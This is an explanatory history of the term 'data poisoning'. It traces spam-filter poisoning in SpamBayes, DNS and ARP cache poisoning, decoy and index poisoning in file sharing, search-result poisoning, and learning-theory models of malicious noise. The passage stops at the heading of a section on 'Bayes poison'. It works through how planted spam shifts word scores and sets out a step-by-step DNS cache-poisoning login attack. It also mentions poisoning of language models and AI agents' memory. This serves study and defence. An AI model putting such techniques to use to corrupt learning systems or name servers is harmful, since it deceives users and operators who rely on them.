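# The term "data poisoning" and the attacks on learning systems that came before it

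## How a learning system is trained, and when it can be attacked

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning system learns. The attacker tampers with the training examples but not the program's code, and the system learns a wrong rule by its ordinary method. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers, malware detectors and language models. Much of the early argument concerned e-mail, and a spam filter is still the easiest example to understand. Researchers in several fields claim to have encountered data poisoning first, and their dispute depends partly on a detail of how spam filters learn.

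### Training on two piles of mail

The first spam filters used hand-written rules. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules before he gave them up, as he recounts in *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002). Looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection but also flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few per cent of spam were hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. So he took about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 others, had a program count how often each word occurred in each set, and used the counts to score new mail. By his figures, the new filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no legitimate mail.

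Graham's two piles are training data, the examples from which a learning system derives its rule. Each message has a label that gives its class, either spam or legitimate mail (which filter builders call "ham"). The counting produces a classifier, the rule that sorts new messages into these classes.

A spam classifier calculates its word scores from its training messages, so accidental patterns in those messages become part of its rule. Volunteers began SpamBayes, an open-source filter based on Graham's idea, in 2002. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* mentions several people who trained the filter on current spam and old ham. It quickly learned to treat anything dated 2001 as ham. This happened without an attacker, but a poisoner exploits the same mechanism.

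A filter can classify a legitimate message as spam (a false positive) or let a spam message through (a false negative). Graham thought that for most users, losing a real message is ten times worse than receiving a spam, since people rarely look through the spam folder. SpamBayes can also label a message "unsure", but it saves users no time if it labels every message that way.

Spammers change their wording, so a filter's owner has to keep retraining it. The program derives the classifier again, or updates its counts, from data that include recent mail. Graham proposed giving each user two delete buttons, one ordinary and one for spam, so that deleting a message would also label it. Retraining works well against clumsy tricks. Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that his filter by then gave the word "Viagra" a spam probability of .9848, and gave "V1agra", a misspelling spammers had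 invented to hide the word, a probability of .9998.

But the same retraining means that strangers supply part of the training data. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology-policy blog, described Bayesian spam filters like Graham's as "trained by the bad guys".

### Two moments of attack

An attacker can strike when the trained system classifies an input, or earlier, when it learns.

An attack at the classification stage is called evasion. The attacker disguises an input so that the system misclassifies it. Spammers do this by misspelling words that suggest spam or by adding innocent words to a sales pitch. One spam got past Graham's filter by luck, because it contained "perl", "python" and "morris", all common in his own mail (he wrote about programming and had a friend called Morris). A spammer who knew his vocabulary could have done this on purpose. Most did not know it and added random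 dictionary words instead. Graham found that these had little effect, because most of them had appeared in neither his spam nor his legitimate mail, so the filter treated them as roughly neutral.

Evasion also happens outside e-mail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025) gives the example of a New Jersey man who, according to federal prosecutors, got fake driving licences past an online identity check as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. He used wigs to fool the face recognition. The wigs did not change the system, so a second fraudster would have needed his own disguise.

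In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the system learns the wrong thing. *SAGE*, a paper on cleaning poisoned data, gives the now standard distinction: evasion manipulates inputs without corrupting the model, whereas poisoning happens during training and can therefore have long-lasting effects (*SAGE*, 2026). Poisoning can also affect messages that the attacker never touched. *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, matches evasion to the older term "exploratory", for attacks that leave training alone, and poisoning to "causative", for attacks that influence it (Biggio and Roli, 2017).

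An attacker can get messages into a spam filter's training data by sending mail to the victim. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) assumes that the attacker writes the body of a message but not its headers, and that the attacker's messages always enter training with the label "spam". In its experiments, control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes useless. If the victim retrains on all incoming mail, the attacker's messages go in with the rest. If the victim labels messages by hand, they still go in, correctly labeled as spam. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes may not keep them out, since the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

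Every label here is correct, yet the filter still learns something harmful. This matters for the history because it shows that poisoned data need not be false, as a spam message labeled "ham" would be.

### The score of a word

SpamBayes breaks a message into tokens, which are mostly words, and computes for each token w a score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = N_S(w)·N_H / (N_S(w)·N_H + N_H(w)·N_S)

N_H and N_S are the numbers of ham and spam messages in the training data. N_H(w) and N_S(w) are the numbers of ham and spam messages that contain the token. A score near 0 means the token is typical of ham, and a score near 1 means it is typical of spam.

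The formula comes from Gary Robinson's modification of Graham's method in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, where he wrote it in an equivalent form that is easier to read. It divides the share of spam messages that contain the word by the sum of that share and the share of ham messages that contain it. Robinson used shares because one person's inbox may be 10% spam and another's 90%, and he did not want that proportion alone to make a word seem to indicate spam.

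Suppose a user has trained the filter on 1,000 ham and 1,000 spam messages, and "meeting" occurs in 100 of the ham messages and 2 of the spam messages. Its score is

2 × 1,000 / (2 × 1,000 + 100 × 1,000) = 2,000 / 102,000 ≈ 0.02,

which makes it a strong sign of legitimate mail. Now 100 further spam messages arrive, all containing the word "meeting", and the filter learns them as spam. N_S rises to 1,100 and N_S(w) to 102, while the two ham counts stay where they were:

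102 × 1,000 / (102 × 1,000 + 100 × 1,100) = 102,000 / 212,000 ≈ 0.48.

The user's correspondence has not changed, and one ham message in ten still mentions a meeting, but the word "meeting" has gone from strong evidence to almost none.

Before using a score, SpamBayes pulls it towards a neutral value if the word is rare. Robinson's rule for this is

f(w) = (s·x + n·P(w)) / (s + n),

where n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score assumed for a word never seen before, and s is the weight of that assumption. He suggests starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5. For "meeting", with more than a hundred occurrences, the correction is too small to notice. It matters a good deal for new words, and it makes them cautious at first: a single spam containing a word that the user has never received gives that word a score of 0.75 rather than 1.

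The filter then combines the scores of up to 150 tokens, those furthest from 0.5, into one score for the whole message, using a statistical test devised by R. A. Fisher. It leaves out every token that scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so "meeting", at 0.48, is no longer counted. By default, a message that scores 0.15 or less is classed as ham, one that scores above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure".

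### What one innocent word does

When a spam message arrives, an innocent word in it helps the spammer by lowering the message's score. Under the SpamBayes rule, a very short message with three words typical of spam, each scoring 0.98, would score more than 0.99, well within the spam range. Adding "meeting", which scores 0.02, would lower the message's score to about 0.72, inside the "unsure" range. Real messages have far more tokens, including those in headers, so one word will seldom lower the score this much.

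Training on the hundred spams changes how the filter scores legitimate mail. Suppose a colleague sends a short message containing "meeting", which scores 0.02, and one suspicious word, which scores 0.98. Before the training, the two cancel out and the message scores 0.5, "unsure". The training raises "meeting" to 0.48, which is nearly neutral, so the same message scores 0.98 and goes into the spam folder. Adding "meeting" to later spam also no longer helps it get through.

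The number of messages this takes depends on the word's history. With the numbers above, 70 spams are enough to raise the score of "meeting" above 0.4, where SpamBayes begins to ignore it, and 175 raise it above 0.6, where it starts to count against a message. A word with no history needs only ten spams to reach about 0.95 under Robinson's rule. Freedom to Tinker described how this could be used for deliberate sabotage. A spammer who wanted people to miss messages about a particular subject could put the target word in his mailings and wait for recipients to mark them as spam. This would work poorly on words already common in a user's legitimate mail, and better on a name about to become news, such as "Fahrenheit" just before the release of Michael Moore's film.

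The same message can therefore be evasion when it arrives and poisoning after the filter trains on it, even if the spammer did not intend both. The history of the term is hard to settle because people discussing spam filters used "poison" for either effect. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) described "Bayes poison" as a spammers' technique for getting a filter to accept a single spam, which would now be called evasion. They then proposed what would now be called a data poisoning attack, in which common words become signs of spam once users train the filter on messages containing them.

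Two years later, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) sorted the attacks by purpose. Type I attacks try to get spam delivered, and type II attacks try to cause false positives by making innocent words look spammy. Graham-Cumming called both poisoning. Sorting by purpose gives different groups from sorting by when the attack happens. A spammer who only wants his message delivered is making a type I attack, but if enough recipients train their filters on it, he also contaminates their training data. Whether that counts as an early case of data poisoning depends on whether the term requires an intention to corrupt the training data or only the corruption.

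### Four accounts of the beginning

Recent papers disagree on a starting date for data poisoning, even within machine learning research. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) says that researchers have studied the subject for "more than a decade" and treats attacks on support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, as foundational. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, goes back further, to computer security work done more than 15 years before the survey. There are more candidates outside that literature, and four accounts can be seriously defended.

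The learning-theory account traces data poisoning to 1985 and the study of malicious errors. In this mathematical model, an adversary replaces a fraction of the training examples with arbitrary ones. The spam-filter account dates the beginning to between 2002 and 2006, when the people who built and tested filters argued about "Bayes poison" and worked out how it might damage later training. The security-research account starts with attacks on systems that learn to recognise computer worms and intrusions. NIST follows this account, dating the first known poisoning attack to 2006 and identifying its target as worm detection. The fraud account holds that researchers only renamed an old practice, because people were already corrupting the data behind automated judgements by planting false records, ratings and reviews, under names such as "shilling".

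These accounts differ on what attackers did and on what "data poisoning" should cover. The first disagreement is over whether anyone outside a laboratory set out to corrupt training data, or whether spammers and fraudsters were only trying to get past a system and sometimes spoiled its training along the way. The second is over whether the term includes theorems about an imaginary adversary, which involve no actual victim; spam filters that may have been contaminated by accident; and fake reviews, which mislead human readers as well as any system that learns from them. Someone who counts all three as data poisoning will date its origin very differently from someone who counts only deliberate attacks on working classifiers.

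## "Poisoning" in computing before it was said of training data

People who worked on computer networks were writing about "poisoning" by 1993, about ten years before the argument over "Bayes poison". They meant planting false entries in a table that other machines consult. Over the next fifteen years the word spread to local networks, spammers' address lists, file-sharing indexes and search engines. Some of these uses are early enough that machine learning researchers could have taken the term from them.

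### A false record in a name server

In the Domain Name System (DNS), machines called name servers translate the names of computers on the internet into numerical addresses and back. A name server that lacks an answer queries another server, passes on the reply and keeps a copy for a limited time in a store called a cache, so it can answer faster next time.

Schuba (1993), in *Addressing Weaknesses in the Domain Name System Protocol*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, called one attack on this system the "cache poisoning" approach. At the time, Unix machines often let a remote user log in without a password if the user's computer had a name on a trusted list. An attacker who ran a name server of his own could get in like this:

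1. He connects to the victim from his own computer. The victim sees only the numerical address, so it looks up the name that belongs to it.
2. The query goes to the name server responsible for that address, which the attacker controls. It replies with the name of a trusted computer.
3. A careful victim then checks the reply by looking up the trusted name, to see whether it leads back to the same address. The attacker has prepared for this by attaching an extra record to his first reply, which gives his own address as that of the trusted computer.
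4. The victim's name server accepts the extra record, although nobody requested it, and stores it. DNS allowed such extras because they often saved a later query.
5. The check finds the false record in the cache. Name and address match, and the attacker is in.

The attacker sends the false record once. The name server then returns it to every machine that requests the trusted computer's address, until the record expires.

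The attack is older than Schuba's thesis, but the term "poisoning" may not be. Schuba followed suggestions by Steven Bellovin of AT&T Bell Laboratories. Bellovin (1995), in *Using the Domain Name System for System Break-ins*, credited Paul Mockapetris, who designed DNS, with discovering the weakness. According to Linux Journal's *Resources*, Bellovin wrote the paper in 1990 but didn't release it until five years later. In a mailing-list post after its release, Bellovin called the problem "DNS cache contamination". Paul Vixie, who maintained the name-server program BIND, preferred "pollute". Vixie (1995), in *DNS and BIND Security Issues*, reported that attackers were already corrupting name servers to redirect login sessions and e-mail.

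Schuba also described a variant he did not test. The attacker asks the victim's name server about a name that only the attacker's server can resolve, and attaches the false records to the answer. By July 1997 Eugene Kashpureff had done essentially this on the public internet, redirecting people from www.internic.net, the site of the domain-name registry, to www.alternic.net. On a network operators' mailing list, one questioner called it "RR poisoning" (an RR is a resource record, a single DNS entry) under a subject line containing "cache corruption". Vixie (1997), in *how to protect name servers against cache corruption*, confirmed the method and called it a publicity stunt. He thought nobody had repeated it because it "only works if you are willing to get caught".

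The same year, the word was used for an attack on local networks. Each machine on such a network keeps a table, the ARP cache (after the Address Resolution Protocol), that matches internet addresses to the hardware addresses of network cards. Volobuev's *Redir games with ARP and ICMP*, a 1997 post to the security mailing list Bugtraq, showed that machines would store an ARP reply they had never requested. He wrote of "cache poisoning" and told readers to "inject the venom" and follow it with another "drop of poison". The attacker had to keep sending replies, about one every 40 seconds, because the entries expired. Tripunitara and Dutta (1999), in *A Middleware Approach to Asynchronous and Backward-Compatible Detection and Prevention*, defined ARP cache poisoning as a "malicious act" and found that it worked against versions of Solaris, Windows and Linux.

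Many people called the same attack "ARP spoofing", and in May 2002 members of a penetration-testing list argued over which name was right. Busleiman (2002), in *Arp spoofing & dsniff*, thought "spoof" was wrong because the attacker modifies a table. Another member distinguished forging a packet from making the victim hold a false address. Trammell (2002) replied that people confused the terms because they usually forged packets to poison the cache. The distinction resembles the later one between evasion and data poisoning, since a forged message deceives the machine that receives it, while an altered table keeps producing wrong answers after the message has gone.

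### Feeding the harvesters

Spammers collected addresses with harvesters, programs that crawled the web and copied anything that looked like an e-mail address. Their opponents responded with list poisoning, publishing pages of invented addresses for the harvesters to find so that spammers would waste effort on dead addresses each time they used their lists.

A script called wpoison generated such pages. Ashworth (1997), in *Spammer web harvesting tool countermeasures*, recommended it on 30 October to North American network operators, who began improving on it within hours. Scheinblum (1997), in the same thread, suggested giving each visiting crawler a different false address, so that spam sent to an address would show which crawler had collected it. Another contributor proposed planting a single address and adding all the mail it received to a database of spam. Contributors also worried about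 "polluting" legitimate search engines, whose crawlers might reach the same pages.

It is hard to tell how well this worked. In *Interesting spamming tool*, a 1998 post to a European anti-spam working group, Simon pointed out that a harvester that sampled many pages shallowly would not stay in the wpoison trap for long. The script's author was more hopeful. According to mattwarden (2000), in *spammers*, he believed that many harvesters, perhaps most, now obeyed the convention by which a website marks pages as off limits to crawlers. If so, the threat of poison was protecting any real address on a marked page. But Holburn (2004), who had used wpoison, doubted in *spam-bot killer* that it was much use, and said that most harvesters read the off-limits list to find out where to go. Neither man gave measurements. Researchers were still trying to improve the bait in 2005, when Andreolini, Bulgarelli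 and colleagues, in *HoneySpam*, proposed "poisoning" spammers' databases with addresses that appeared to work.

Here the defenders did the poisoning, and they readily called it that. As with rat poison, the word implied an intent to harm but not wrongdoing. So people who fought spam had been using "poison" for several years before they applied it to what spammers did to their filters.

### Songs and search results

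Record companies and other copyright holders used similar methods against file sharing. They released decoys, files with the right title and the wrong contents, a practice that *Content Availability, Pollution and Poisoning in File Sharing Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Christin, Weigend and Chuang, 2005) called "item poisoning". People who tried to download Madonna's "American Life" often got a recording of the singer telling them off. In the paper's simulations, a small number of decoys made a file seem much harder to find.

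Index poisoning took less effort, since it required no files. A file-sharing network has an index that lists which computers hold which song. *The Index Poisoning Attack in P2P File Sharing Systems* (Liang, Naoumov and Ross, 2006) described how attackers filled such indexes with records of files that did not exist. A user who picked one saw the message "more sources needed" while the software kept searching. One attacking computer could add thousands of these records for a single song.

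In April 2005, Liang and colleagues collected an hour of advertisements for ten popular songs on FastTrack, the network behind the program Kazaa. They suspected users who advertised unusually many versions of one song of being decoy sources. They judged that a version was probably nonexistent if only these users advertised it, and probably a corrupted file that had spread if ordinary users had it too. Attempts to download the files showed that these judgments were right more than 96% of the time. The suspected decoy sources made up less than 7% of users but supplied over 77% of the advertised copies. For eight of the ten songs, between 65% and 95% of copies were fake or corrupted.

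The press was applying the word to search engines by 27 November 2007, when the trade magazine eWeek published Vaas's report *Malware Poisoning Results for Innocent Searches* (2007). Attackers had loaded more than 40,000 web pages with malicious software and common search phrases (CGISecurity, *SEO + Hacked Hosts Rig Google to Deliver Malware*, 2008). A network of hijacked computers then posted links to these pages in blog comments and elsewhere, which raised the pages in the search rankings, often to the first page of results. Researchers later took up the term. *deSEO*, a 2011 paper by John, Yu and colleagues on "search-result poisoning", analysed an attack that involved over 5,000 web domains and drew more than 81,000 visits.

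### How training data fits, and where it doesn't

All of these attacks target a trusted store of data that accepts entries from strangers. The attacker adds bad entries once, or adds more from time to time, and they mislead whoever consults the store afterwards. The attacker does not need to break in, because the store normally accepts outside entries.

A spam filter's training data, which include mail from strangers, fit this pattern well.

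The comparison is weaker for how one bad entry does damage. A name server looks up a record and returns it, so a single false record makes the answer for one name completely wrong and doesn't affect any other name. (The "memory poisoning" of AI agents, which plants text for an agent to read back later, is closer to this.) A learner combines its records. In the earlier example, the score for "meeting" started at 0.020, and one extra spam containing the word raises it only to 0.029, so an attacker needs many messages. Each one also very slightly lowers the score of every word that has appeared in both ham and spam but is missing from the new message, because the total number of spam messages has gone up.

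Blending also makes the damage harder to find and undo. In 1997 Vixie advised checking for a corrupted cache by sending the same query to two name servers and comparing the answers. A spam filter's score for "meeting" can't be checked this way, because the right score depends on one person's mail. An administrator who finds a false DNS record can also delete it, whereas poisoning with correctly labeled spam leaves no false entry to delete.

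Search engine poisoning is the older case closest to the poisoning of training data. Because a page's rank depends on many links, the attackers in 2007 needed a network of computers to post enough of them.

### Pollution, contamination and other words

There were several alternatives to "poisoning", and they differ mostly in what they imply about intent. Christin and colleagues drew the clearest distinction, using "poisoning" for deliberate attacks on a particular item and "pollution" for the accidental spread of badly encoded or truncated files, which behaved almost like random noise.

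Other writers did not keep to this distinction. Liang and colleagues used "pollution" for the deliberate spreading of corrupted files, and wrote of some "natural" poisoning, which arises when an index holds outdated records. Even CITP's *Can P2P Nets Be Poisoned?*, a Princeton blog post that explained the distinction in its first paragraph, later referred to "pollution strategies", which would have to be deliberate. Vixie also used "polluters" for attackers.

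"Contamination" describes the state of the data without suggesting, as "poisoning" does, that someone corrupted them deliberately. The distinction is useful because accidents can do the same damage as attacks. Vixie described a case in which someone accidentally gave one of the internet's central name servers some stray records for a domain called ARPA. That server passed them to the other central servers, which passed them to every name server on the internet, and soon nobody could translate an address into a name.

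In "noise injection", "injection" implies that somebody put the material there, but "noise" suggests that its content is random, and a good poisoner chooses content carefully. "Tampering" clearly implies intent, but it also suggests that the attacker got at something he had no right to touch. That fits someone who edits stored labels better than a spammer who sends mail and lets the filter learn from it. "Mis-training" describes the result without implying blame, so it would cover the SpamBayes users whose old ham misled their own filters.

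### Did machine learning borrow the word?

"Search-engine poisoning" and "index poisoning" appeared too late to have inspired "Bayes poison", which people were already discussing by 2004. The remaining candidates are DNS and ARP cache poisoning and the poisoning of spammers' lists.

List poisoning is the most likely source of the word as used of spam filters. People who fought spam had known about wpoison since 1997 and were still discussing it in April 2004, in the middle of the years when the term "Bayes poison" was in use. The researchers who wrote about "pool poisoning" in worm detection probably took the word from cache poisoning instead, since that was a standard term in network security.

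The word did move between other fields. *Pong-Cache Poisoning in GUESS* applied the term "cache poisoning" to a file-sharing protocol. Nicolas Christin co-wrote both the 2005 paper on file sharing and a study of "search-engine poisoning" based on more than 5 million search results (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014).

In machine learning, by contrast, none of these papers and posts documents anyone borrowing the word from earlier computing for training data, so the link is only plausible. The first people to write "Bayes poison" may have had wpoison in mind, or they may have taken the word from ordinary English, in which people spoke of poisoning wells and minds long before the word was used in computing.

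## The view that learning theory came first: malicious errors from 1985

By 1985, eight years before Schuba's thesis on DNS cache poisoning, one of the founders of learning theory had described an adversary who feeds a learner bad examples. By 1988, two others had proved a limit on how many bad examples any learner can withstand. The founders did not use the word "poison", but if they were describing data poisoning, it was defined and studied mathematically before the first known attack.

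### Contaminated measurements

Statisticians had worried about bad data for longer still. Suppose an astronomer averages 100 measurements of a quantity whose true value is 10, and a clerk copies one of them down as 1,000. The average rises to about 19.9, while the median (the middle value) hardly moves. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber gave the problem a general form, now known as the contamination model. Each measurement comes from the distribution

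(1 − β)·Φ + β·H,

where Φ is the bell curve that the statistician expects, β is a small fraction, and H is an unknown distribution of whatever else has got in. Huber looked for the estimate that would hold up best, in large samples, under the worst possible symmetric H. His answer treats small deviations as an average does and large ones as a median does, which limits how far a single measurement can pull the result.

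Learning theorists later used the same ingredients as the contamination model, a fixed rate of bad data and a guarantee against the worst case. The contamination model, however, does not include anyone who wants the estimate to be wrong. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credited Tukey with recognising in 1960 that standard methods could fail badly when the data departed only slightly from what they assumed. Tukey worried most about departures too small to notice, since he expected statisticians to catch the gross ones. A careful poisoner would also rely on small departures, but Tukey was thinking about the shape of error distributions.

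### An adversary who supplies examples

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of learning now called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The learner receives random examples labeled by an unknown rule, the target, which gives every input its correct label. It must produce a rule that misclassifies less than a fraction ε of future examples. It may fail with a probability of at most δ, because a random sample can be unrepresentative. These limits must hold for every target in a given class, however common or rare the different inputs are.

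In this first version all the examples were correct. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) was mainly about a type of rule that people seem to like using, such as "a message is spam if it contains 'free' and 'offer', or 'click' and 'prize'". Valiant also considered what happens if some examples are wrong, and he put no restriction on how they might be wrong.

Kearns and Li (1988), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, turned this into a general theory, which they published in a journal version in 1993. Each time the learner requests an example, one of two things happens:

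1. With probability 1 − β, the learner gets an honest example, drawn at random and correctly labeled.
2. With probability β, an adversary supplies the example and may choose any input and any label.

The adversary knows the target, the distribution of honest examples and the learner's internal state. He has unlimited computing power and can adapt each bad example to what has happened so far. His only limit is that he can't choose when he gets to supply an example. The learner's final rule is judged only on honest examples, so reproducing the adversary's examples doesn't help.

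### Two targets that produce the same data

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can reliably get its error below ε unless

β < ε / (1 + ε).

A learner that aims for an error below 10% can therefore withstand at most about 9.1% malicious examples (0.1/1.1). For an error below 1%, the limit is about 0.99% (0.01/1.01).

The proof constructs an attack. Kearns and Li gave the learner separate sources of positive and negative examples, a common arrangement at the time. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a simpler version with a single source, which a small mailbox is enough to illustrate.

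Suppose the mailbox receives only two kinds of message. Nine in ten are a colleague's reports, which are certainly ham, and the rest are copies of a newsletter. The learner has to find out whether this user regards the newsletter as ham or spam, so there are two possible targets, which differ only on the newsletter. The adversary knows which target is true, and on each of his turns he submits the newsletter with the wrong label.

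Suppose β is 1/11, about 9.1%. Of 1,100 training examples, about 1,000 are honest, consisting of 900 reports and 100 newsletters with the right label. The other 100 are newsletters that the adversary has given the wrong label. The learner therefore receives 900 reports, 100 newsletters marked "ham" and 100 marked "spam". It would receive the same data if the user felt the opposite way about the newsletter. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Whichever label the learner chooses for the newsletter, under one of the two targets it gets every newsletter wrong, which is 10% of honest mail.

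The adversary succeeds when wrong labels on the newsletter are as frequent as right ones, which happens when β = (1 − β)·ε, or β = ε/(1 + ε). If he has more turns than this, he can use the extra ones to give honest examples. With fewer, the right label is in the majority, and a learner that goes with the majority is safe. The argument applies to any class containing two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, which includes almost every class of practical interest.

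An obvious way to cope with malicious errors is to pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. Kearns and Li proved that this works, given enough data, if β is below ε/4. It does about as well as a fixed rule can, since its error approaches β/(1 − β), which is the same limit solved for the error, as Blanc (2026) explains in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*. But searching for the best rule can take impractically long. The limit is much lower for learners that see examples of only one class. Kearns and Li showed that when a rule requires some combination of n yes-or-no features to be present or absent, the tolerable rate for a learner that sees only positive examples is below ε/(n − 1). With 21 features and a 10% error goal, this is 0.5%.

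### Why malicious errors do more harm than mistakes

Random mistakes are far easier to tolerate than malicious ones. If a careless clerk flipped 30% of the labels in the mailbox at random, about 70 of every 100 newsletters would still be labeled correctly. Diochnos explains that when a fraction β of labels is flipped at random, a rule whose true error is R disagrees with a fraction β + (1 − 2β)·R of the resulting labels, so the best rule still has the fewest disagreements as long as β is below one half. The perfect rule would disagree with 30% of the clerk's labels, and a rule with a true error of 10% would disagree with 34%.

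The difference depends on the adversary's power to choose examples, not only on his malice. Diochnos also considers an adversary who gets his turns at random and can change an example's label but not the example itself, and learning is then no harder than with random flips. At an error rate of 9.1%, this adversary could mislabel only about 9 of every 100 newsletters. The adversary in Kearns and Li's proof wins because he can keep submitting the newsletter, so all his errors fall on one uncommon input.

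A spammer has this power too, since he decides what to send and how often. This is the best reason to see malicious errors as an early form of data poisoning. But the proof depends on wrong labels, as Mahloujifar, Diochnos and a third colleague pointed out (2018). In the SpamBayes experiments by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, all the attack messages were correctly labeled as spam. The model of malicious errors allows any examples, including correctly labeled ones, but the proof doesn't show how much harm an adversary could do with those alone.

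Kearns and Li's bound is also a poor guide to how a particular filter will perform, because it measures only the damage that no learner can avoid. If an adversary supplies 1% of the examples, a learner can keep its error close to 1% by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, provided that some rule available to it would sort the honest mail perfectly. SpamBayes was far from the best possible learner, and the same 1% was enough to make it useless.

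### An adversary who sees the data first

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, gave the adversary more power. In their model he sees the complete set of honest training examples, picks a certain fraction of them, and replaces those with whatever he likes, rather than waiting for random turns. A journal version followed in 2002.

In the mailbox, 1,000 honest examples would include about 100 newsletters. The nasty adversary needs to replace only 50 of them, or 5% of the data, with wrongly labeled copies to leave the learner with 50 of each. With 10% he could replace all 100, leaving no correctly labeled newsletters. At a 5% rate, an adversary in the older model would also supply 50 wrongly labeled newsletters, but about 95 correctly labeled ones would outnumber them, because he can add bad examples but can't choose which good ones to remove.

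The general limits follow the same pattern. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) state in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that, at noise rate β, the lowest error a fixed rule can guarantee is β/(1 − β) under malicious errors and 2β under nasty noise. Keeping error to 10% therefore requires a noise rate of at most about 9.1% under malicious errors and 5% under nasty noise. For 1% error, the limits are about 0.99% and 0.5%.

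The bound of ε/(1 + ε) assumes a fixed rule, which always gives the same answer to the same input. A filter that tossed a coin for every newsletter would get half of them wrong, or 5% of all mail, whichever target was true. Kearns and Li wrote that their results also held for rules that toss coins, but they were wrong about this bound. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proved that such rules can tolerate slightly more than ε/(1 + ε). In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that coin tossing can at best halve the lowest error possible under malicious errors, but they could get close to that limit only with more examples than there are possible inputs. In April 2026 Blanc found a method that gets close to it with a reasonable number of examples. A learner aiming for 10% error can then withstand malicious errors in up to one example in six,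 or about 16.7%. Under nasty noise, coin tossing lowers the best possible error from 2β to 1.5β, or to β if the learner knows how common each kind of input is.

### Noise or poisoning?

Several researchers who study attacks have traced their subject to this work. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) set out the Berkeley group's category of causative attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, and said there that the earliest theoretical work they knew of on learning in the presence of an adversary was Kearns and Li's. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) trace online poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts examples as they stream into a learner, to Valiant. Among theorists, Blanc and colleagues describe the study of malicious and nasty noise as closely related to data poisoning.

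In November 2026, Diochnos argued for distinguishing noise from poisoning. In his usage, noise arises while the data are being generated. Chance decides which examples the adversary may tamper with, and there is no budget set in advance. A poisoner has a budget, chooses which examples to target, and can add examples or alter existing ones. By this test, Valiant's adversary produces noise, however malicious the adversary is, so the malicious errors of 1985 would not count as the first data poisoning.

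Diochnos's distinction matters because the choice of targets can greatly change what an adversary can do. Blanc and colleagues compared malicious errors with nasty noise for efficient learners, meaning those that run in a reasonable time. When the learner must cope with any distribution of inputs, whatever can be learned efficiently under one can be learned efficiently under the other, with a somewhat larger error. But when the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap can be arbitrarily large, assuming a standard conjecture in cryptography. For some classes of rules, an efficient learner can reach high accuracy despite malicious errors at a certain rate, yet no efficient learner can reach even 51% accuracy against nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate.

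Diochnos's distinction is less convincing as a line between learning theory and data poisoning. The nasty adversary has a quota and picks his targets, so he passes both tests. He dates from 1999, before the argument over "Bayes poison" and the worm-detection attack that NIST dates to 2006. Kearns and Li had come close even earlier, remarking in their journal version that their results would also cover a stronger adversary who may "modify in any manner a fixed fraction" of the sample.

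Chance decides when the malicious adversary gets his turn, but this also matters little for an attacker who can only add examples. In the mailbox, the adversary supplied about 100 of 1,100 examples. Someone who mailed 100 newsletters to a user with 1,000 honest messages, and got the wrong label attached to them, would leave the learner with the same data. The 1985 model describes an attacker who can add to the training data, roughly as a spammer can, while nasty noise describes one who can also alter what is already there, like an insider with access to the stored examples.

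Diochnos introduces the distinction to simplify the discussion in a textbook chapter, and he acknowledges that some early work treated poisoning as an extreme case of noise. He is proposing how to use the words from now on, which doesn't settle what the earlier writers had discovered.

### Faulty teachers and bad connections

It is harder to show that the early theorists were worried about attackers. Kearns and Li did mention errors "possibly maliciously generated by an adversary", but their examples were accidents. An expert system might be trained by "an occasionally faulty teacher". Examples sent electronically might pass through unreliable equipment, and hardware errors might mangle data unpredictably. Kearns and Li assumed the worst because they saw no good reason to believe real errors would be well behaved.

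The stronger adversary, who can alter a fixed fraction of the sample, is the closest thing to a poisoner in Kearns and Li's paper. But they thought even this adversary was a realistic model of accidental "error bursts", which occur when transmission equipment fails repeatedly for a short time.

A defender of the learning-theory account can reply that a guarantee against every possible error, whatever its purpose, covers the errors an enemy would choose. The proof also contains a method that anyone who had read the paper in 1988 could have tried on a working system, which is finding an uncommon kind of input and submitting it with the wrong label as often as it appears with the right one.

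Someone defending a spam filter would have learned little about spammers from the malicious error model. Its adversary knows everything, has no expenses, and aims only to push the error above ε. He doesn't care whether the learner lets spam through or throws away real mail, although Graham thought the second was ten times worse for most users. Kearns and Li didn't discuss how anyone would come to control 9% of a training set, or what he would gain from it. There is a very good case that they proved the first limit on what corrupted examples can do to any learner, but only a weak case that they foresaw people corrupting examples on purpose.

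Barreno and colleagues restated the bound in 2006 with the same formula but a different meaning for β. Kearns and Li had used β for the rate at which errors occur, while Barreno and colleagues described it as the fraction of training points that the adversary controls.

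## The view that spam-filter builders came first: "Bayes poison", 2002 to 2006

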